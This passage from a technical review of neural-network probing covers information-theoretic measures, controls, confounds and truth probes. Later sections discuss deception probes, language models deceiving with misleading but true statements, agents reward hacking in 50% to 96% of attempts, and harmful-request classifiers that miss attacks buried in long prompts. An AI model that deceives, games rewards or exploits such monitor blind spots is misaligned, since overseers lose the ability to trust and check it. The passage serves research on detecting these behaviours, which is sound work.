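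The choice of V is therefore part of the finding. Hewitt and colleagues treat it as a hypothesis about the form of the relationship between activation and quantity. A simple V also makes usable information practical to estimate. Xu and colleagues bound the estimation error in terms of the number of examples and the complexity of V, whereas mutual information is hard to estimate for vectors with many entries. But usable information is defined by the best probe in V, so it doesn't reflect how many labelled examples it takes to find that probe.

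### Counting the cost of learning

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, count the bits needed to provide the probe as well as those needed to transmit the labels. In their setup, a sender and a receiver both have the activations, but only the sender has the labels and must transmit them in as few bits as possible. If both have the same trained probe, a label takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the probe gives it. A correct label with a probability of 0.95 takes 0.07 bits, and one with a probability of 0.05 takes 4.3. But the receiver doesn't start with a trained probe, so the description length also has to include the bits needed to provide one. Voita and Titov use two methods to calculate this total.

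The variational code transmits the probe explicitly. It describes the weights θ by a distribution β, which is broad for weights whose exact values don't matter, and charges for the difference between β and a starting distribution α that both sides know:

L_var = KL(β ‖ α) − E_{θ∼β} Σᵢ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures this difference in bits. The other term is the average number of bits needed to encode the labels yᵢ given the activations xᵢ. A probe that memorises a tag for each of thousands of words needs many precisely set weights, which makes the KL term large.

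The online code avoids sending weights. The two sides agree on a training procedure and the sender transmits the labels in blocks. The first t₁ labels cost log₂ K bits each, where K is the number of classes. Both sides train the same probe on those labels, use it to code the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. With S blocks in total, the length is

L_online = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ p_{θᵢ}(labels in block i + 1 | their activations), for i = 1 to S − 1

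The table works this out for eight labels with two classes, sent in blocks of 2, 2 and 4.

| Labels sent | Probe trained on | Probability of each correct label | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | nothing | 0.5 | 2 × 1 = 2 |
| 3–4 | labels 1–2 | 0.8 | 2 × 0.32 = 0.64 |
| 5–8 | labels 1–4 | 0.95 | 4 × 0.074 = 0.30 |

The total is about 2.9 bits. If the labels were random, the probe could do no better than give each one a probability of 0.5, for a total of 8 bits. Overconfidence would increase the total. A probe that gives its predicted class a probability of 0.8 but is right only half the time uses an average of 1.32 bits per label.

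Voita and Titov applied both codes to ELMo, using Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech tags and random control tags. Their probe had two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. ELMo's layer 0 consists of fixed word vectors.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags (%) | Accuracy, random tags (%) | Online code, real tags (kilobits) | Online code, random tags (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
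| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

At layer 1, accuracy is only 5.6 points higher on the real tags, but the code for the random tags is more than five times as long, at over half a bit per word compared with about a tenth of a bit for the real ones. The variational code gave similar lengths, 85 kilobits for the real tags and 470 for the random ones. Some of this contrast comes from comparing accuracies instead of error rates, which already differ by a factor of three (2.5% and 8.1%). Layer 0 is better evidence for the method because the real tags still have the shorter code there, even though the probe is more accurate on the random tags. The code is shorter because the probe learns the real tags from fewer examples.

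Training with the variational code also removed hidden units that took more bits to describe than they saved in encoding the tags. At layer 1, the probe for real tags kept 55 and 35 units in its two hidden layers, while the probe for random tags kept 272 and 260. Researchers who use this method don't have to choose a probe size by hand.

Description length was also more stable than accuracy. Voita and Titov tried ten probe settings on layer 0. Description length showed the real tags as easier in all ten, but accuracy did so in only two. Changing the random seed could reverse the ranking of layers 1 and 2 by accuracy, but not by description length. The method is still used, for example in *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026), which combines the online code with a control task to probe a time-series model.

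### How much data the answer depends on

A weakness of description length is that the size of the dataset can change which of two layers scores better, as *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) shows. Suppose one layer contains a copy of the label that is wrong 10% of the time, and another contains data from which a learner can work out the rule perfectly, but only after about 100 examples. Encoding each label takes about 0.47 bits with the noisy copy. With the other layer, it takes 1 bit for each of the first 100 labels and none after that. The noisy copy therefore gives a shorter description of 100 labels (47 bits against 100) but a longer description of 1,000 (470 bits against 100).

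Whitney and colleagues propose that researchers decide in advance what loss counts as success. Researchers can then report how many examples the probe needs to reach that loss, or add up the loss above that level during training, which gives the surplus description length. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) instead subtracts the trained predictor's loss on test data, so the measure works for a dataset of any size. In the eight-label example, if the final probe also gives new labels a probability of 0.95, the excess is 2.94 − 8 × 0.074, or about 2.3 bits.

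Pimentel and Cotterell, who helped make the mutual-information argument, later revised it along similar lines in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021). They measure the information that a learner can extract after seeing N labelled examples. By this measure, processing a sentence can add information, and giving the learner more input can make its predictions worse. With very few examples, probes on BERT overfitted and did worse than predictions from the frequency of each class. As N grows without limit, the measure approaches usable information. Plotting it against N shows whether a comparison between two layers depends on the amount of data, which a single number cannot show.

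### Plotting accuracy against complexity

Description length also combines accuracy and complexity into one total, and the researcher's choices affect how much complexity counts. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) object that a researcher using the variational code could pick a starting distribution α that lets a favoured probe be encoded in few bits. The online code doesn't need α, but the description length it gives still depends on the type of probe and how it is trained.

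They propose plotting accuracy against complexity for many probes and keeping those that no other probe beats on both. These form the Pareto frontier. Suppose three probes have complexities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6, on a scale from 0 to 1, and accuracies of 90%, 95% and 93%. The probe with 93% is off the frontier, because the one with 95% is both simpler and more accurate. The area under the frontier summarises the rest:

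0.90 × (0.5 − 0.2) + 0.95 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.745

They measured complexity by the rank of a linear probe's weight matrix, by the matrix's nuclear norm (a measure of its overall size), and by how accurately the probe fits shuffled labels on its training data. The third measure also works for non-linear probes.

Neither simplicity nor accuracy was a sensible goal by itself. The simplest probes did best with a one-hot code, which only identifies the word. Choosing a probe only for accuracy amounts to building the best possible tagger. Even when accuracy was compared across the full range of probe complexity, as measured by the nuclear norm, one-hot codes and fastText both allowed higher accuracy than BERT at every complexity on parts of speech in Basque, Finnish and Turkish.

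*Pareto Probing* attributes this to the task, since a word's identity nearly determines its part of speech. On the harder task of finding the head of each word in a sentence, the area for English was 0.57 for BERT and 0.40 for fastText. BERT also led in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, but not in Marathi, where it scored 0.25 and fastText scored 0.27. Probing for a harder quantity can therefore affect the comparison more than using a better measure of complexity.

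### Adding the activation to a baseline

Comparing a probe on activations with a baseline probe on word vectors can also mislead. Suppose word identity alone gives the right tag 90% of the time, and a layer contains only the information needed to settle the other 10%. A probe on that layer alone might be 30% accurate, 60 points below the baseline, even though the layer contains exactly what the baseline lacks.

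Conditional probing, introduced by Hewitt and colleagues, gives the probe both inputs. If B is the baseline vector and R the activation, the score is

Perf([B; R]) − Perf([B; 0])

where Perf is the probe's performance, the brackets join two vectors end to end, and 0 is a vector of zeros. In the example, the combined probe could reach 100%, so the layer would get a score of 10 points.

This helps with the earlier dispute about which ELMo layer is better for parts of speech. Hewitt and colleagues used linear probes and first subtracted the usable information in ELMo's word vectors from that in each layer, which left 0.20 bits for the first layer and 0.16 for the second. With conditional probing, the figures were 0.22 and 0.20. Half of the gap between the layers had come from the second layer losing information that was already in the word vectors. In RoBERTa, a transformer similar to BERT,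 information about part of speech seemed to fade in the later layers, but the part that the word vectors lacked persisted into much deeper layers.

### Matching the probe to the network's own parts

*The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2022) suggests basing the family of probes on the network's architecture instead of leaving the choice to the researcher. To find out how much information a component could extract from the activations it receives, a researcher trains a probe with exactly the same form as that component. A network's final layer usually computes weighted sums and converts them to probabilities, so the matching probe for that layer is linear.

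For grammatical structure they chose the attention head, because attention is the only part of a transformer that combines information from several tokens. A head scores each pair of words i and j as

α_ij = (K r_i)ᵀ (Q r_j)

where K and Q are matrices of weights, and then turns the scores into proportions that add up to 1 for each word. The probe has new K and Q matrices, which they trained so that the proportions give a high probability to the sentence's correct grammatical tree.

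They estimated that an English sentence contains 31.2 bits of information about its tree, and their probe extracted up to 28.0 of these, or 90%, from BERT. It extracted up to 82% from RoBERTa and 89% from ALBERT, two related models. When they forced K and Q to be equal, as in some earlier syntax probes, the probe extracted at most 23 bits. It extracted far less from an untrained BERT than from the trained models. The percentages may be somewhat too high, because the 31.2 bits is an estimate from a trained network that may have missed some information.

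BERT's actual attention heads produced nothing that closely resembled these trees. The result therefore shows only that a head of this form could extract the structure. It is still unknown whether BERT's heads extract it jointly or don't use it at all. Even so, the principle lets researchers justify their choice of probe without relying on their own idea of simplicity.

### When a small non-linear probe is the right tool

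The bottleneck principle also supports using small non-linear probes on the middle layers of a transformer, because each layer typically contains a much larger non-linear network of its own. Besides attention, a layer usually has a network with one hidden layer, which is often several times as wide as the residual stream. A small probe might have one hidden layer of only 100 or 200 units.

*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) also requires that a family of probes not depend on the coordinates used for the activations. If someone rotates, stretches or shifts activation space, the family should still contain a probe that makes the same predictions. Linear and quadratic probes both meet this requirement. Quadratic probes can also multiply pairs of entries, so one could read the colour of an Othello disc from m and t, because the colour is their product.

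A non-linear probe is most useful when a linear one has failed and the researcher wants to know whether the information is missing or just in another form. It is also worth trying when the quantity depends on a combination of others, like the colour of a disc. If the linear probe already does well, a non-linear one usually adds little. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), the non-linear probe added at most 0.75 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.22 across four training runs. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* reports an average gain of 0.037 AUROC on held-out medical facts, and in an earlier round of tests the confidence intervals overlapped in 15 of 16 conditions. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) found that non-linear probes were more accurate but led to the same conclusions.

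Which probe scores higher can depend on the amount of data. In *Anticipating Errors Before Generation* (2026), the non-linear probe scored lower than the linear one in 11 of 12 comparisons on a dataset of 565 examples. On another dataset, with 15,384 examples, it scored higher in all 12, by 0.007 to 0.032 in F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. The two datasets also differ in what the probes had to predict, so size may not be the whole explanation. Still, a non-linear probe's failure to score higher on a few hundred examples is weak evidence that there is no non-linear structure to find.

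To show that a non-linear probe helps, a study must compare it with a properly trained linear one. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) examined ten cases in which adding a vector to a model's activations made the model perform a task. The logit lens, which applies the model's own output weights to an earlier layer, could not read the answer in any of them. A non-linear probe recovered it in five, and the paper concludes that the information in those five was non-linear. But the paper's only other decoder was a version of the logit lens that rescales and shifts each entry, so a linear probe trained on the same labels might have recovered those answers too.

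The gain also needs a baseline, because a stronger probe can get more out of an untrained network too. A researcher can fit both probes to the baseline as well and report

net gain = (non-linear − linear, on the trained network) − (non-linear − linear, on the baseline)

Two earlier results, each with an untrained network as the baseline, show how much this can matter.

| Probing task | Gain on trained network (points) | Gain on baseline (points) | Net gain (points) |
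|---|---|---|---|
| Othello-GPT, black, white or empty | 18.7 | 1.3 | 17.4 |
| ELMo's first layer, parts of speech | 0.1 | 0.8 | −0.7 |

*When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) makes a similar comparison for spatial relations in captions, using CLIP, a model that matches text with images. A non-linear probe scored 0.214 in an early layer, higher than a linear probe. But a non-linear probe scored 0.218 and a linear probe scored 0.359 when given only a list of the words in the caption. The non-linear probe's higher score in the early layer is therefore not evidence that CLIP encodes spatial relations non-linearly.

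Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, compare the selectivity of linear and non-linear probes, using random labels as the baseline. Across 25 language models, the non-linear probe was less selective on average, both for a word's grammatical form and for its base form, such as "walk" for "walked". They infer that the extra capacity went partly into memorising. That inference is doubtful for base forms, because a probe has to identify the word to find its base form, and the same ability helps it with the random labels. The control therefore penalises an ability that the task requires.

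A useful report gives the scores of the linear and non-linear probes, their spread over several training runs, the number of hidden units, the amount of training data, and the non-linear probe's gain over the linear one on a baseline. A gain much larger than the baseline's shows that the linear probe missed something about the quantity as labelled. But a linear probe may succeed with different labels, as it did with "mine" and "yours" in Othello-GPT, so researchers should try alternatives before concluding that a representation is non-linear.

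## Is the probe reading the quantity or something that goes with it?

A probe can pass the controls described so far and still predict the label from the wrong feature. Suppose most of the true statements in a dataset are about cities and most of the false ones are about chemistry. A probe that detects the topic will do well on held-out statements without any information about truth. Topic is a confound, a feature that varies with the label. Selectivity doesn't reveal it, because a probe can use topic without memorising anything. A comparison with an untrained network may not reveal it either, since training probably makes topics easier to read. The best check is to test the probe on data where the confound no longer varies with the label, such as true statements about chemistry.

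### Neighbouring words

Researchers who probe for grammar usually give the probe one word's activation at a time. They reason that a simple probe can't work out a sentence's grammar from one word, so the network must have done it. *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features* (Kunz and Kuhlmann, 2020) questions this, because a word's activation also reveals its neighbours. At BERT's best layers, a probe with one hidden layer identified the next word 62.3% of the time and the previous word 51.2% of the time, from a vocabulary of 8,282. At the bottom layer, where activations do not yet reflect context, its accuracy was about 12% at most.

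A probe could therefore label "run" as a noun because "the" comes before it, even if the network doesn't represent "run" as a noun. Kunz and Kuhlmann call this the context-only hypothesis and argue that none of the usual baselines can rule it out. Comparison with an untrained network doesn't, because both networks carry information about neighbouring words and the trained one might carry it in a form the probe can use more easily. But their results don't show that probes rely on neighbouring words. In Zhang and Bowman's experiments with recurrent networks, probes identified neighbouring words best from the untrained network, yet identified parts of speech better from the trained ones.

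Researchers can sometimes remove the examples that a cue solves. Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, did this for 17 standard datasets. In one, whose labels give the type of phrase each word belongs to, looking words up in the training data was enough to label 89.9% of the test set. When those words were removed from the test set, a linear probe's accuracy fell by 12% on BERT and by 25% on a copy of BERT with random weights. The full test set had therefore understated BERT's advantage over the random copy.

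### Truth and the word "not"

Truth is a harder case because many features go with it. Researchers want truth probes because a language model may output a falsehood even when its activations contain the right answer. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained non-linear probes on 6,084 true and false statements about six topics, including animals, companies and inventions. They trained each probe on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so it couldn't succeed just by learning about one topic. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt the experiment on a larger model, LLaMA 30b. Their probes were 69% to 88% accurate on the six original topics, depending on the topic and layer.

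Hardly any of these statements contained a negation, so Levinstein and Herrmann tested the probes on sentences like "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". They also trained new probes on a wider set that included the affirmative version of every test statement and negated statements from another topic. The ranges below cover three layers.

| Topic | Affirmative statements | Negated statements | Negated statements, after wider training |
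|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

Accuracy well below 50% is informative because guessing would not produce it. A probe might, for example, detect only whether a city and a country belong together.

| Statement | True? | Do the city and country belong together? |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | yes | yes |
| Paris is in Japan | no | no |
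| Paris is not in France | no | yes |
| Paris is not in Japan | yes | no |

This probe would get every affirmative statement right and every negated one wrong. The real probes got some negated statements right and others wrong, so they may have picked up a mixture of features.

Training on enough negated statements could remove this confound, but Levinstein and Herrmann argue that others will remain. Researchers can only label statements when they are sure of the answer, and such statements also tend to be widely believed, easy to look up and present in textbooks. A probe for "widely believed" would do as well on them as a probe for truth, or even better if some labels reflect a popular error. For example, Levinstein and Herrmann point out that one of the original datasets includes the statement that humans have five senses, which is not clearly true. A truth probe would be most useful for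 statements whose truth people don't know, but nobody can label those statements.

### Searching for truth without labels

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to train a probe without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. It turns each yes–no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", into two texts, one answering "Yes" and one answering "No". It then subtracts the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" activation, and does the same for "No", so that the probe can't simply detect the last word.

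A linear probe gives the two texts probabilities of being true, p⁺ and p⁻. Training minimises the average over all questions of

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second stops the probe from giving everything a probability of 0.5. For example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. Probabilities of 1 and 0 give a loss of zero, but so do 0 and 1, so the loss doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true". Burns and colleagues used whichever reading was more accurate on the test set, so accuracy could not fall below 50%.

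Across five language models and ten datasets, the method was 71.2% accurate on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. In another test, the prompt began with wrongly answered questions. This misled only one model, UnifiedQA, whose own accuracy dropped from 80.4% to 70.9%. The probe's accuracy went from 82.1% to 83.8%, which suggests that the activations still contained the right answers.

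Levinstein and Herrmann tried the method on LLaMA 30b with simple statements and their negations. The loss was low, but accuracy was only 50% to 57%. At two of the three layers they report, the probe gave affirmative statements an average probability of at least 0.97 and negated ones at most 0.04, so it had mostly learned to detect negation. These figures come from a probe with a hidden layer. A linear probe could hardly have separated the two groups this way, because subtracting each group's average gives both the same average score. But Levinstein and Herrmann tried several versions of the method, and none predicted truth much better than chance.

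### Other features that satisfy the same loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss does not single out truth. Take any yes–no feature of the questions, such as whether a question mentions an animal, and let h be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. A probe that sets p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h has a loss of

[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0

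The proof shows that such a probe exists, but there may be no linear one. The probe must score the "Yes" text high and the "No" text low for questions about animals, and do the opposite for other questions. It therefore needs the product of the answer and the feature (whether the question is about animals). A linear probe can't compute that product from separate directions for the two, as with the colour of an Othello disc. Experiments are needed to find out whether the problem arises in practice.

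Farquhar and colleagues tested the unsupervised methods on film reviews, using Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. Each review appeared in a pair of texts, one labelling it positive and the other negative. With ordinary prompts, the methods classified the reviews well. The researchers then added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each pair. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and many runs of contrast-consistent search, which differed only in their starting weights, distinguished "Banana" from "Shed" with 100% accuracy.

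In a more realistic version, the prompt included an opinion of the review from an expert called Alice. The researchers chose this opinion at random, and the methods predicted it instead of the review's sentiment.

Farquhar and colleagues conclude that these methods find whichever feature is most prominent. They also cite an estimate that a much simpler method is 97% to 98% as effective. It takes the direction along which the differences between paired activations vary most, without using the consistency loss. Labels would have solved the problem with "Banana", because a random word can't predict them, but not the problem with Alice if she had usually been right.

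### Transfer between kinds of statement

If a probe works on statements very different from those in its training data, a confound can explain its success only if it is present in both. Marks and Tegmark tested their truth probes this way. They trained the probes on comparisons of numbers, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", and on similar statements using "smaller". In the two larger Llama-2 models, these probes were more than 95% accurate on statements about the meanings of Spanish words, a result that topic and wording can hardly explain.

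Text probability is a more plausible confound, because language models learn to predict text and true statements are often more predictable. The correlation between truth and the largest model's log probability was 0.85 for statements that place cities in countries and 0.95 for the Spanish statements. With "not" in the sentence, the correlations became −0.63 and −0.89, because "France" is a likely continuation of "The city of Paris is not in" even though it makes the statement false.

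Marks and Tegmark therefore trained another probe to distinguish likely from unlikely endings in text that made no factual claims. This probe was accurate on the Spanish statements but worse than chance on datasets where probable statements tended to be false, so probability alone cannot explain the truth probes' success.

Probes trained only on "larger than" did much worse. Garg compared their published results with those of a predictor that used only the wording. On "smaller than" statements, the wording predictor got 0% right, while the truth probes got 7% right in the middle-sized model and 55% in the largest. Beating the wording predictor is a poor standard here, because 7% means that the probe's direction was almost exactly backwards for the new statements, and 55% is close to chance. Training on both kinds of comparison improved average transfer, just as adding negated statements did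 for cities.

Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that, because they used only simple and uncontroversial statements, they could not distinguish truth from "commonly believed".

### Later tests of truth directions

Recent results suggest that a truth probe's success depends on the layer and the kind of statement. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) trained probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. From layer 4 onwards, probes trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" were nearly perfect on other statements of that kind. But between layers 4 and 10, their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, meaning they ranked almost every false statement above the true ones. In the middle layers, the probes began to work on both kinds.

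That doesn't explain Levinstein and Herrmann's failures, because they probed the last few of LLaMA 30b's 60 layers. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), which tests several models of increasing ability, suggests that transfer to negated statements depends more on the language model than on the probe. This could well be right, since LLaMA 30b is an older model. But the paper uses a very low threshold for successful transfer, counting any AUROC above 0.5.

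Poulis and colleagues also made the statements harder, as in "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund". A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five, while one trained on lists of five reached 0.82. Truth was therefore decodable for the longer lists, but the first probe's direction did not capture it. A probe trained on single-step sums averaged an AUROC of 0.96 on simple facts about cities, but one trained on two-step sums scored below 0.65 on three-step sums. The harder statements were also longer, which the researchers concede may have contributed.

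The prompt also affects the probe direction. For simple facts, the directions found when the prompt first asked whether the statement was correct were almost at right angles to those found without the question. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) cites other evidence that truth probes are sensitive to paraphrases and typing errors. It tests whether removing confounds in the answers helps a probe trained on one dataset work on others.

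*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that probes trained on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tests for common misconceptions, had AUROCs of only 0.39 to 0.66 on three other datasets and 0.18 to 0.47 on a fourth, HaluEval. A probe trained on HaluEval reached 0.99, and its direction was almost at right angles to the TruthfulQA direction.

Training on three datasets and testing on a fourth worked better. For Mistral-7B, scores on two datasets were 42 and 33 percentage points higher than with training on TruthfulQA alone. The older GPT-2 models gained at most 5.2 points.

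Ying and colleagues found that probes for five types of truth transferred well to one another in Llama-3.3-70B. Probes trained on sycophantic lying did not transfer to these types, and probes trained on what they call expectation-inverted lying did even worse, with an AUROC of about 0.28. A probe trained on all the datasets did well on all of them, which Ying and colleagues take to mean that the model has general truth directions. This result is weaker evidence than success on a dataset left out of training, because the probe might have combined several separate directions, as the imaginary latitude probe did with its country directions.

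### Detecting deception

A deception probe needs examples in which a model deceives, and researchers often get them by instructing the model to do so. The instruction is a confound, because a probe could detect that the model was told to deceive and might then fail when a model deceives someone without being told to. Bajwa and Poesio excluded the instruction's own tokens when they trained their deception probes, but attention layers can carry information about the instruction to later tokens, so a probe could still detect it.

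Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues studied linear probes for strategic deception in a 2025 paper. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) examines two possible weaknesses of lie detectors, role-play and spurious correlations. Role-play is a problem because a model playing a fictional character may output falsehoods without deceiving anyone.

Deception doesn't require falsehood either. Someone who is asked whether a report is finished, and hasn't finished it, might answer "I worked on it all weekend", which may be true. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) reports tests of three language models, some of which could reliably deceive with statements that were misleading but not false. A perfect truth probe would classify such statements as true, so better transfer between kinds of truth would not help it detect this deception.

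### Detecting reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning a reward through a shortcut that defeats the purpose of the task, such as copying a known solution when the instructions forbid it. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (Goodfire, 2026) reports reward hacking in 50% to 96% of attempts on three benchmarks for AI agents by three capable open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max. Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, used a difference of means on simple synthetic code examples to find a direction that accompanies the behaviour.

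To check what the direction represents, the company looked for internet text that scored highly along it. One passage described manufacturers who design computers to do well on speed tests instead of in normal use. Another described a machine-learning system that hid information it would need later. Neither passage looks like the training examples, so the direction probably doesn't just represent a style of code.

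But the people who wrote these passages about cheating weren't cheating themselves. The direction may therefore represent the topic of cheating, in which case an agent that considered a shortcut and rejected it could also score highly. A good test would be to score honest attempts that mention cheating.

Goodfire reports that its probes generalise well beyond their training data and catch cases missed by language models that monitor an agent's written reasoning. Interpreting these results also requires the false-alarm rate, because a probe that flagged every attempt would catch every case.

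### From short prompts to very long ones

Kramár and colleagues faced a similar confound when they built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Many harmless prompts are also about cybersecurity, so the researchers included harmless requests that resemble attacks, such as a question about how a famous data breach happened. A probe that detected only the topic would flag nearly all of these. The probe they selected flagged 6.7% of the short ones and 91.4% of short attacks.

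Prompt length caused more trouble. Most of the probes learned only from short prompts, but the test data also included long prompts made largely of code. This kind of difference between the data a probe is trained on and the data it is used on is called distribution shift. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In the long attacks, the harmful request came before the code, after it or just before its last part.

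| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Maximum, in training and use | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Attention in training, maximum in use | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Attention within windows, then maximum | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
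| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The linear probe missed almost every long attack because averaging diluted the few harmful tokens. The attention probe can give harmful tokens more weight, but its weights are still shares of a fixed total, so a great many harmless tokens can outweigh them. The methods based on the maximum instead compute

score = Σ_h max_j (v_h · y_j)

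where y_j is token j's activation after a small non-linear network, and each v_h is a learned direction. This avoids the dilution but, as the table shows, can greatly increase false alarms.

The chosen probe is a compromise between the two. It computes an attention-weighted average within each window of ten neighbouring tokens, then takes the highest of these averages. An attention probe trained on long prompts worked about as well, but took 22 times as much compute to train.

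Kramár and colleagues compared methods by a weighted average of nine error rates, in which false alarms on ordinary prompts count most. The selected probe's error was 2.64% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's was 2.04%. They say at one point that another version of the probe outperforms all the language models, but its published error is 2.50%, also higher than Flash's. They also give the weight for missed attacks as 5, but the published averages match a weight of 2. With a weight of 5, the errors would be about 4.2% for the selected probe and 3.1% for Flash. Flash is somewhat more accurate on these figures, but the probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run.

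Combining the probe with Flash gave a lower error than either method alone. The probe was used for cases where its score was very high or very low, and Flash was used for the uncertain ones, about 8% of all cases.

The paper also reports that a combination can beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. If every prompt cost the same, sending 8% of them to Flash would cost about a twelfth as much as sending them all, so the lower figure must come from sending fewer prompts or mostly short ones. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the cost saving is much more certain than the accuracy gain.

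### Predicting where a probe should work

Researchers can make a transfer test more demanding by saying in advance where the probe should fail as well as where it should succeed. Li and Kim did this for grammaticality. If their difference-of-means probes read grammaticality, a probe trained on one kind of error, such as a verb that doesn't agree with its subject, should also detect other kinds. It should not detect properties that tend to go with grammaticality, such as whether a sentence is plausible, true or easy to picture, and probes trained on those properties should not detect grammatical errors.

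They trained probes on each of 40 datasets of grammatical errors and tested every probe on all 40. Averaged over 25 language models, 55.9% of these tests succeeded. Leaving out tests on the kind of error a probe was trained on lowered the success rate by only about 2 percentage points. When they tested grammaticality probes on the other properties, 11.2% of tests succeeded, and when they tested probes for those properties on grammaticality, 11.5% did. The strict prediction was that none would, so the probes pick up some of these other properties. Success across grammatical errors ranged from 8% in the smallest Pythia model to 94% in Llama-3.1-8B.

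Grammatical sentences are more probable on average, so Li and Kim reversed that relationship in the probe's training data by taking grammatical sentences from the least probable 20% and ungrammatical ones from the most probable 20%. A probe that relied on probability would have learned to treat improbable sentences as grammatical and done badly on normal test data. But average accuracy fell by no more than 3.2 percentage points in any model.

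They also removed the part of the probe's direction **w** that it shared with the other properties. If **v** is the average direction for those properties, the corrected direction is

w′ = w − [(w · v) / (v · v)] v

This made almost no difference to the success rate. When **v** was instead the average of other grammaticality directions, the corrected probes could no longer recognise grammatical sentences, which shows that the correction can remove a signal that the two directions share.

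In five of the strongest models, Li and Kim also tested English-trained probes on other languages, including Russian, Hebrew and Mandarin Chinese. In the Llama models, the success rate was only slightly lower than for probes trained on the language being tested, but in OLMo-7B and Qwen3-4B it was much lower.

All these tests used a lenient standard for success, a margin of 5 points over shuffled labels. Even in those five models, accuracy on English averaged only 66.6%. The contrast between 55.9% and about 11% is good evidence that the probes mainly read grammaticality, though not very accurately.

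## Does the network use what the probe reads?

Suppose a network stores a place's latitude q twice, as the activation (q, q), and outputs the first number. A probe on the second number predicts latitude perfectly, even though the network doesn't use that number. For a place at 50 degrees north, changing the second number to −35 leaves the output at 50, while changing the first makes the output −35. We can't tell from the probe's score which number the network uses, because the two are always equal in the data. A probe trained on both numbers with a penalty would put half its weight on each, so its direction would combine the number the network uses with the one it ignores.

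### Properties that the task did not need

Real networks also carry information that doesn't help with their training task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For some networks they kept only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense was the same in every example and couldn't help with the task. They did the same with singular subjects and singular objects, and trained comparison networks on equally large samples of the ordinary data.

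They then probed all the networks on separate sentences that varied in tense and number, using probes with one hidden layer. These are the accuracies for a recurrent network that averages its activations over the sentence. Guessing would give 50%.

| Property | Ordinary data | Property held constant | Ordinary data, new word vectors | Property held constant, new word vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
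| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% | 63.8% | 63.1% |
| Subject number | 79.5% | 78.8% | 68.5% | 69.1% |
| Object number | 76.1% | 75.5% | 63.9% | 63.8% |

Holding a property constant barely changed the probes' accuracy. Much of the information came from word vectors pretrained on large amounts of text. When the networks learned their word vectors from scratch, probe accuracy fell by 10 to 20 points but stayed above chance. Some of the remaining accuracy may come from information that an untrained network would also pass on.

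Ravichander and colleagues also built an artificial task in which the network had to classify whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. They inserted a "c" into half of the strings at random, which did not affect the answer. A probe could still detect the "c" with accuracy well above chance. The probe was less accurate on smaller networks, although these did the main task just as well, so spare capacity may be one reason networks keep information the task doesn't require.

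### Removing a property and watching the output

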